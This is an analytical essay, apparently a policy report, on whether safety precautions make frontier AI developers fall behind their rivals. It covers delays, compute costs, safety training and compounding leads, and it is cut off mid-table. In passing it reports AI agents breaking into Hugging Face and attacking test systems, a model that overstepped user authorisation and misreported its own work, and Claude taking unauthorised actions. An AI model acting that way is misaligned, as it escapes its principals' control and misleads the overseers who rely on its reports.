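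This is the most direct challenge to Leong's claim, because it implies that careless developers lose resources. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, since an assistant that deletes its owner's files will not sell well. It is less plausible for harm to other people, since a customer may be happy with a model that also helps a stranger plan an attack. Liability is supposed to cover such cases, but courts are slow and no company can pay for more damage than it is worth. CNA notes that a few weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta, without admitting wrongdoing, had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The threat of lawsuits is evidently real, but it did not stop Meta from building the products that led to them.

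### Whether caution protects incumbents

Critics also suspect that leading companies ask for caution to keep competitors out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that would suppress cheaper open-source models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". The analyst Holger Mueller asks whether Anthropic wants to freeze the market while it is ahead. Fudan University includes all three criticisms in its analysis and adds that, three days before its June statement, Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

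A joint pause looks especially suspicious under antitrust law. Felstead explains that American courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose, because such agreements are so likely to harm customers. Features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the defence. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulations.

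These are good reasons to examine the proposals closely, but a company's interest in a rule does not show that the rule is wrong. Airlines with good safety records may gain when regulators ground a careless competitor, and passengers gain too. Opponents of a slowdown also have interests. Nvidia sells chips to the competing developers, and strict rules would make it harder for Meta to catch up.

Different rules would favour different companies. A pause would preserve the current ranking, so it would help whoever was ahead when it began. Mandatory testing would let a newcomer overtake the leaders by building a better model that passed, but its cost would fall more heavily on small companies. A $20 million test is 0.2 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion, and 20 per cent of the budget of one that spends $100 million. Amodei's proposal would reduce this problem by applying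 only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which would exempt most small developers. This exemption is some evidence that he does not want the rules mainly to keep out small competitors, although it would not help a newcomer trying to build a frontier model.

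## What caution costs in time and money

A developer that postpones one stage by six weeks may fall less than six weeks behind, because its engineers can work on something else in the meantime and its chips can serve customers or train smaller models. But precautions can also set a developer back by more than the delay they cause, if they use computing power on every later model or make the finished product worse.

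OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026 and described what they had done. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, which want to convince regulators that they made a sacrifice without alarming investors about the expense.

### Pauses in training

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way of running code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI said the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give figures for either.

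OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the run restarted on 28 August, when some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. OpenAI had moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first, so the delay probably fell mostly on capability research. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September and said it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards.

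In mid-August, OpenAI seemed to be bearing these costs while Anthropic avoided them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, and suggested that the two companies might end up on different release schedules. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed down too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and OODA Loop's brief of the same title report that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

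On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay at Anthropic, which moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei expects them to recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

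Outsiders cannot check the length of this delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training begins. The critic still believes the schedule moved, because Anthropic had told investors in its October share prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The same prospectus warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

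Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. How much work this loses depends on how much the new model would have helped. Measured at the old pace, researchers lose about a day and a half of work if the new model would have made them 10 per cent faster than the old one, and two weeks if it would have doubled their speed. The same wait therefore sets research back further as AI does more of it.

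### Delays to release

A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but it may still be able to use the model internally, in which case its research can continue at nearly full speed. Delaying training slows research but lets income continue at first, because existing products stay on sale and the loss appears only when the next model is late. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, while pretraining was on hold.

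The clearest case of a lost release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September not to ship. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or report accurately on its own work. She also described a trade-off, because a model that keeps strictly within its instructions may give up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at avoiding such "laziness", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Some of the persistence that customers would have paid for may therefore have come with the behaviour that made the model unsafe.

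OpenAI did not lose everything it had spent on the model. The blogger Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning, which would avoid repeating the expensive pretraining. The model's predecessor was also less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a recent model to sell. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If he is right, much of this delay was ordinary quality control, and a reckless company would have gained little by releasing the model.

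Anthropic probably gave up more with Mythos. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In his November essay, he claimed more broadly that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't.

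Safety concerns have caused long delays before. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that holding back the first version of Claude had delayed its release by roughly six months. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Claude went on sale. Six months was a large part of the chatbot market's early history, and a company would have found it hard to know beforehand how much that time was worth.

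Some of the new delays are likely to recur. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's requirements for evidence of safe behaviour "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company also wants to make structured safety documents a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company has to repair a weak training environment only once, but it has to write a new safety document for every run. Only recurring delays make a careful developer fall further behind with each generation.

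### Staff and computing power

After its summer incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, Axios reported. It also gave pretraining researchers security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. By the end of November, dozens of technical staff had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, according to UA.News. Anthropic said it had dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

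The salaries are a minor expense for a company of this size. Even if each of the 150 engineers cost $1 million a year, three months of their time would come to $37.5 million, less than 0.05 per cent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it sold shares to the public in November. The company loses more by giving up the other work those engineers would have done. Engineers who know how to train frontier models are scarce, and a company cannot hire 150 more in a month.

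Part of this work also helps the company compete. A developer whose model is stolen loses some of its lead, so even a purely selfish company would pay for a good deal of security. Counting all 150 engineers as a safety cost therefore overstates what Anthropic gave up for other people.

The most useful figure for computing power is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its own models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used to run them, with large differences between types of work. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which use more computing power.

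If the company had a fixed number of chips, monitoring at that rate would leave five-sixths of them for the work itself, and a ten-week job would take twelve weeks. If it could buy or rent more chips, it could still finish in ten weeks but would pay about a fifth more. The 20 per cent applies only to the work being monitored. If that work used half of OpenAI's chips, the overhead would equal about 10 per cent of its total computing power.

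Plans to use computing power for safety are weaker evidence of what caution costs than records of actual use, because a company can announce a large safety budget and spend very little of it. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it then had to a team called Superalignment, which was to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

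### Safer models and worse ones

Safety training can make a model less capable. The effect is easiest to measure in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained such a model on examples of how to respond to harmful requests. Training on short, direct refusals cut the share of harmful answers from about 60 per cent to under 1 per cent, but accuracy on mathematics and science problems fell by about 31 percentage points. When the examples instead included a full chain of reasoning, accuracy fell by only about 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers about 31 per cent of the time.

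The direct refusals probably did so much damage because they taught the model to stop reasoning. Better examples reduce the loss. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) selected 1,000 examples in which the model reasons about a written safety policy before deciding how to respond. Training on them improved safety scores by an average of 40 per cent across four tests, while reasoning ability fell by an average of 1.1 per cent across five. The two experiments used different models and tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but how much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training depends a great deal on how developers do it.

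Both experiments added safety training to a finished reasoning model, using far less data than a large company would. OpenAI says it applies its alignment methods throughout reinforcement learning, which gives it more chances to correct a loss of ability. The 31-point fall therefore shows the risk of one crude method, but it is a poor estimate of how much ability OpenAI's or Anthropic's models lose through safety training.

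Developers can also add filters without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters that read a user's requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. In automated tests with 10,000 attempts to get past the safeguards, the filters reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and increased refusals on real customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

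A year later, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced the extra running cost to about 1 per cent. The new system checks the model's internal activity, which uses little computing power, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful filter. It refused about one harmless request in 2,000. A company that spends $10 billion a year on running its models would save about $2.3 billion from the change. A careful developer that waited for the new system would hardly notice its cost and would avoid the real price disadvantage of adopting the first one.

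Safeguards may disrupt customers' work more often as models become more capable. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might have to approve an action before the model continued, while tasks run by software that called the model directly would end. A business that runs such tasks overnight could reasonably prefer a competing developer with fewer checks.

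But some safety work makes a model more useful. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on people's judgements of which answers were better. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion adjustable values to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used in pretraining. The extra training lowered scores on some standard language tests, but mixing in more of the original training data recovered most of the loss.

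That work taught models to do what users wanted, which every company has reason to pay for. Companies have the same reason to pay for some newer safety work. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of attempts instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-6 Astra never did so, and still solved some of the tasks honestly, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI considered Astra more capable and better aligned than the older model. This shows that a developer can improve both at once, though it doesn't show how capable Astra would have been without the alignment work.

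A reckless company would probably do this kind of work anyway to keep its customers. The remaining cost of safety therefore comes mostly from precautions that benefit other people, such as refusing to help with weapons or delaying a model that might escape from its owner.

### What six weeks is worth

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. At that pace, six weeks is worth about 1.7 points, or less than an eighth of a year's progress. Whether this changes who is first depends on how close the competitors are. If the company that delays and its rival both advance by 14.5 points a year, and the delay costs the full six weeks, the result is:

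| Lead before the delay | Lead in points | Lead after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 0.5 points behind |
| 3 months | 3.6 | 2.0 points |
| 6 months | 7.3 | 5.6 points |
| 12 months | 14.5 | 12.8 points |

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, a six-week delay could easily change which American company is first, but would use up only about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The case against a delay of this length is therefore much weaker for America as a whole than for a single company.

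A week's delay may also set a developer back further than it used to. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reported. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress on such tasks as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

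Being 1.7 points behind matters most when customers all want the best model, as in the winner-takes-all races described earlier. If customers care more about price, reliability or the software they already use, a company can be slightly behind for two months and lose very little. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. Its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, but funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

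A proper measure of how long safety precautions delay a frontier model would count the days between the start of pretraining and release when the next step was ready but had to wait for a precaution. It would leave out testing that ran alongside other work and subtract any days that testing saved by catching a fault early. A developer could measure the effect on performance by training two copies of the same base model with equal computing power, one with its safety training and one without, and giving both the same tests.

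METR's access to Anthropic's data and staff suggests that outsiders could do at least the first part. The same measurements at a less careful company would show how much of the delay a reckless developer avoids. Without them, the 2026 pauses support an estimate that safety precautions delay each model by weeks to a few months, and that the longest delays affect release more than training.

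## Whether a head start grows, holds or fades

A developer that pauses work for six weeks as a safety precaution is six weeks behind when it resumes. How much that delay matters a year or two later depends on how the developer's resources grow.

### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose two developers follow exactly the same path, with the follower a month and a half behind the leader, and neither learns from the other.

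Under linear growth, a single delay matters less and less over time. Suppose a leader and a follower each gain one unit of resources a month, but the follower starts a month and a half later. After a year, the leader has 12 units and the follower has 10.5, so the gap is an eighth of the leader's total. After five years they have 60 and 58.5, and the same gap of 1.5 units is a fortieth of the leader's total.

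If resources double every six months, a follower 1.5 months behind always has 2^(−1.5/6), or about 84 per cent, of what the leader has. The absolute gap also doubles every six months. When the leader can afford 100,000 chips, the follower can afford about 16,000 fewer, and six months later about 32,000 fewer.

Growth can also be faster than exponential, if having more resources raises the growth rate itself. A simple formula for this is

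R = 1/(T − t),

where R is resources, t is the time in months and T is the month in which the formula would give infinite resources. Nothing real becomes infinite, so growth has to slow before then. With T = 24, the leader grows at a rate of about 4 per cent a month at the start and 33 per cent a month by month 21. This table gives the leader's resources divided by the follower's:

| Month | Linear growth | Doubling every six months | R = 1/(24 − t) |
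|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| 21 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.50 |
| 23 | 1.07 | 1.19 | 2.50 |

The follower is a month and a half behind throughout the table, so a constant lag in months can go with a shrinking, steady or growing advantage in resources. Until about month 16, growth that feeds on itself gives the leader a smaller advantage than ordinary doubling does, so a year of data showing a small advantage would not rule out a runaway lead later.

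### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Being ahead seems to bring in money. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue. It called constant releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Falling behind seems to have the opposite effect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the company's share prospectus, Zvi links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals' models. He expects a better model to restore growth in the fourth quarter.

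If customers switch that readily, income alone gives the leader only a temporary advantage. To make a head start grow, the leader has to use what it gains to produce the next model sooner. Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that using Claude internally "compounds these gains" and strengthens its "leadership position", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Since April 2026, this internal use, valued at the prices customers pay, has been worth more than the company's monthly payroll, excluding share-based pay. Zvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not complete the loop of using each model to build the next.

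Anthropic announced in September that Claude was significantly helping to build its own successor, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). By Anthropic's own count, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company is also selling shares, which gives it a reason to describe its lead as self-reinforcing.

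The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The review took 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (reported in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

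METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. This partly answers Todd, who argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and its abilities might have come from an unusually large increase in compute.

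The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests also have clear answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

### How strong the feedback has to be

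Doubling research speed once makes the leader faster, but its pace won't necessarily keep increasing. Suppose each generation of models takes twice as much research as the last, because the easy ideas run out, and the first takes 12 months. If each new model makes researchers 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did, the next two generations take 16 and 21 months, and the feedback fades. If each makes them 2.5 times as fast, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and the intervals keep shrinking. The dividing line is a factor of two, at which every generation takes 12 months.

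In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback in AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. That is compatible with METR's finding, because AI can double the pace of research without speeding it up enough to produce the next doubling. Progress would then still depend on how fast companies add chips, money and staff.

Individual productivity is a poor guide to the strength of the feedback. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express, double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier. If they were right, but the model sped up only 55 per cent of the work needed for a new generation, the whole process would go about twice as fast. Even if AI did that part instantly, the process would go only about 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45 per cent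 would take as long as before. To accelerate the process much further, AI would have to speed up the remaining work too, which might include waiting for experiments to run. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent this.

Lines of code are an even less reliable measure. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how much coding agents sped up Anthropic's researchers, using the formula M^β, where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the formula gives a 2.83-fold speed-up. A version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code gives 2.33 to 2.66. Both estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. For that increase,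 the same formula would give a 6.7-fold speed-up, over three times METR's estimate of the actual acceleration. Either the extra lines are worth less, or writing code is no longer the bottleneck in research.

Other evidence casts doubt on Anthropic's denial that its pace had doubled. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had in July might plausibly have already crossed its early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe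 from them was low.

Evidence from the wider industry is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures of capability, beginning around when reasoning models appeared. A straight line best fitted a fourth measure, which is based on a programming test called WeirdML. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. There was also only about a year of earlier data, which made a change harder to detect. If the acceleration is confined to skills that developers train for, a leader's advantage would be greatest in those skills. They include coding, which speeds up AI research.

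### If the feedback became strong enough

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could dominate the world without attacking anyone. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but if growth keeps getting faster, the leader pulls further ahead. He argues that if this lasted long enough, the leader could eventually produce over 99 per cent of the world's output, but only if it tried hard to.

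A short lead becomes decisive only if the acceleration continues through an enormous amount of growth. Under the formula R = 1/(T − t) with T = 24, a leader with a six-week head start on one equal rival reaches 99 per cent of their joint resources only about 11 hours before T, when its resources have grown almost 1,600-fold. With a six-month head start, its resources must grow about 390-fold to reach the same share. If a shortage of electricity or factories stopped the acceleration after a tenfold increase, the leader with the six-week head start would have only about 1.6 times as much as its rival.

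Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. Trade is another obstacle for a leading AI company, because selling its best models to everyone also helps its rivals and their suppliers grow. "Trying hard" may therefore include not selling those models to everyone.

One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks catching up would become much harder once AI did the research. No human employee would know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit, and the commenter expects it would be fairly easy to stop AI systems from leaking them. A leader far into AI self-improvement would also be hard to hack. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

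The part about leaks seems too optimistic, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test in July 2026. But the commenter is right that how long rivals take to catch up today depends partly on people who talk, publish and change jobs, so current lags may be a poor guide to a period when few people understand how the newest model works.

### How quickly followers catch up

For now, leads at the top are short. Epoch AI has recorded 17 changes of lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Most would have ended before a company could build a data centre with the proceeds.

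That record shows that the leading companies often overtake one another. A company outside the leading group has less reason for hope, because a few developers could keep swapping places while everyone else fell further behind. Open models, whose files anyone can download and run, are a better test of how far capability spreads. Epoch AI puts them about four months behind the best models, and the UK's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a longer estimate in June, when it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

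Followers can match a leader's earlier results with less computing power because methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a follower a year behind needs about 35 per cent as much computing power as the leader used, and one two years behind needs an eighth. Algorithmic progress therefore limits how long a particular ability stays exclusive, but it doesn't make followers equal to the current leader, who can use the better methods too and has more chips.

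Public release dates also understate a developer's lead, because a company can use a model as soon as training ends. If a developer finishes a model in February and releases it in June, and a follower matches it in October, the lag appears to be four months but is actually eight. According to The Indian Express, METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that interpretation much harder to defend.

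Rivals have unreleased models as well, so a company's real lead can be larger or smaller than its released models suggest. If two companies' released models are equally capable, but one company withholds its models for four months before release and the other for one, the first is three months ahead. A company that delays a release for safety can still use the model in its own research, so a hastier rival does not necessarily gain an advantage.

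### What catching up does to a persistent advantage

A reckless developer that skips precautions on every model gains more time with each generation. In the earlier example, a hasty developer needs 12 months per generation and a careful one needs 15. If the hasty developer gains 14.5 points a year on Epoch's index, the careful one gains 11.6 without copying, so the gap grows by 2.9 points a year.

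Now let the careful developer learn from its rival, so that it closes part of whatever gap exists. A PitchBook analyst note on Anthropic puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) at 6 to 12 months. This is probably a rule of thumb for investors more than a measurement, but it is enough for an illustration. The gap stops growing when the careful developer recovers 2.9 points a year by learning, which happens at

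2.9 × half-life in years / ln 2.

This gives a lead of 2.1 points for a half-life of six months and 4.2 points for a year, or between 7 and 15 weeks of the leader's progress. So the hasty developer stays ahead as long as it keeps skipping precautions, but its lead stops growing. If both developers' own work went twice as fast and the half-life stayed the same, the lead would be the same in weeks but twice as large in points.

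Resources can outlast the technical lead that brought them. According to the PitchBook note, customers who have built a model into their own software find it troublesome to replace, even after its benchmark lead fades. This seems to conflict with Zvi's account of Anthropic's weak quarter, though both could be true if old customers stay and new ones choose the best model.

An advantage in computing power can also last. Anthropic has committed to buying nearly $900 billion of computing power through 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. The company said that capacity costs significantly more under short contracts than under long ones. A developer that raises money while it is ahead can lock in years of cheaper computing power, which rivals do not gain by matching its model seven weeks later. But the developer must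 pay for most of that computing power even if its customers leave, so a long contract can cause serious financial problems if it loses its lead.

### Copying from a rival's outputs

One way to catch up is distillation, in which a follower sends the leading model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The leader may have needed months of trial and error in reinforcement learning to get those answers, whereas the follower can start from finished examples. The follower still needs a capable base model and its own chips, and its model learns best what the questions covered.

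Asianet Newsable notes that distillation can bring Anthropic revenue, because the copiers pay for the answers, but that it is unclear how long this demand will last. Anthropic has been trying to limit the practice. Its amended prospectus gave no further detail on this revenue, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the company's early income comes from rivals paying for answers that help them catch up.

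Distillation works against the developer that releases first. Rivals need to query a model to train on its outputs, so a company that rushes a model to market also lets them start learning from it sooner. For Leong's argument, this means that releasing early partly conflicts with keeping a technical lead.

Knowledge about how a company works can spread the same way. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company redacted so much of METR's evidence partly because publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He also mentioned commercial sensitivity, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A careful developer that wants outsiders to verify its safety may therefore have to give up some of the lead that a secretive developer would keep.

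### What being second costs in science

Scientists also race to be first. In *Scooped!*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the structures of proteins, to find teams that had been working on the same structure independently. Teams that lost the race were 2.5 per cent less likely to publish their work and 18 per cent less likely to get it into a top-ten journal, and they received about 20 per cent fewer citations than the winners.

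So even in a field that formally honours whoever comes first, the winner gets far less than the whole prize. If AI were similar, race models in which the winner gets everything would greatly exaggerate the reward for haste. But a protein has one correct structure, so a second team that finds it adds little beyond confirmation. The second company to reach a given AI capability may offer a cheaper or more reliable product, so it could lose less than the second team of biologists. It could also lose more, if the winner's income buys a faster start in the next race. A developer that lost a fifth of its resources with each defeat would have only about a third left after five in a row (0.8⁵), whereas one that won every other race might be barely affected.

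In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein found more competition over proteins that looked more important beforehand, and teams finished those structures faster but less accurately. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The teams gave up quality for speed even though losing the race carried only a modest penalty, so a short-lived lead may be enough to encourage haste in AI as well.

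### Catching up helps reckless followers too

Fast catch-up helps a careful developer that is behind but hurts one that is ahead. Suppose a careful developer leads a reckless rival by three months and finds a fault that will take four months to repair. If it stops to make the repair, the rival reaches the same capability a month before the careful developer can resume, and may ignore the fault. With a lead of a year, the careful developer could make the repair and still be eight months ahead. Anything that shortens the catch-up lag, including theft and distillation, also shortens the time a careful leader can spend on precautions without losing its lead.

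A follower that steals a model or trains on its answers gets much of its ability without having to copy the leader's monitoring, restrictions on customers or months of testing. A careful follower can also see which of a hasty leader's products cause accidents and avoid the same mistakes. How much this helps depends on whether the leader discloses its accidents and whether the early ones are small enough to learn from.

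The present evidence fits leads of weeks or months among the top companies better than leads that keep growing. METR's finding is the main reason to doubt that leads will stay this short. If Anthropic alone advanced 1.9 times as fast as a rival for a year, a rival that had started level would end the year nearly six months behind. The lead would then be unlikely to keep changing hands every seven weeks, at least once Anthropic released its models. If AI is speeding up every leading developer by a similar amount, they could go on overtaking one another at twice the pace.

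To find out whether head starts are growing, holding or fading, evaluators could give the same private tests to each leading developer's best model on the day it finishes training, whether or not the company plans to release it, and repeat this over several generations of models. METR has had this kind of access at Anthropic, but a study of one company cannot measure the gap between companies. If the gap grew in months while AI did more of the research, head starts would be compounding. If it stayed the same in months while everyone sped up, it would still widen in capability. If progress became twice as fast and the gap in months fell by more than half, followers would be catching up, and any advantage a developer had gained by skipping precautions would be shrinking.

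## How careful and less careful companies have fared

If moving faster brings in more resources, the less careful AI companies should by now have more money and computing power than the careful ones, unless accidents have reversed their gains. Checking this requires ranking companies by how careful they are, which is harder than ranking them by revenue because outsiders cannot see how much a company has slowed down to be careful.

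### Measuring caution

The most detailed public ranking is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. It used evidence available by 3 June and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, with each expert grading the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

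Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for its preparation for AI that is at least as capable as people.

The grades partly measure openness. The institute admits it cannot verify what companies write about themselves and struggles to tell poor practices from limited disclosure. It cannot see how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft. Two of the ten indicators under "information sharing" reward companies for answering the institute's own questionnaire and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

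Two of the six areas, governance and information sharing, cover how a company is organised and what it publishes, neither of which has to delay a model. Averaging the letter grades for all six areas puts Anthropic 0.45 points ahead of OpenAI. Leaving those two out reduces the gap to about 0.28. The grades are also based on evidence from before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unauthorised actions.

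SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates the safety plans that companies publish. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. The top two companies and the bottom one are in the same order as in the index, but Anthropic's lead is much smaller, at two percentage points. The two sets of ratings are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety plans.

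A company could score well on both measures even if it has never held back a model. The scores are reasonable evidence that Anthropic takes more precautions than xAI, but weak evidence that it takes more than OpenAI.

### Grades and resources

The resources of the five leading American developers do not follow their grades closely:

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Revenue in 2025 | Recent funding | Computing power |
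|---|---|---|---|---|
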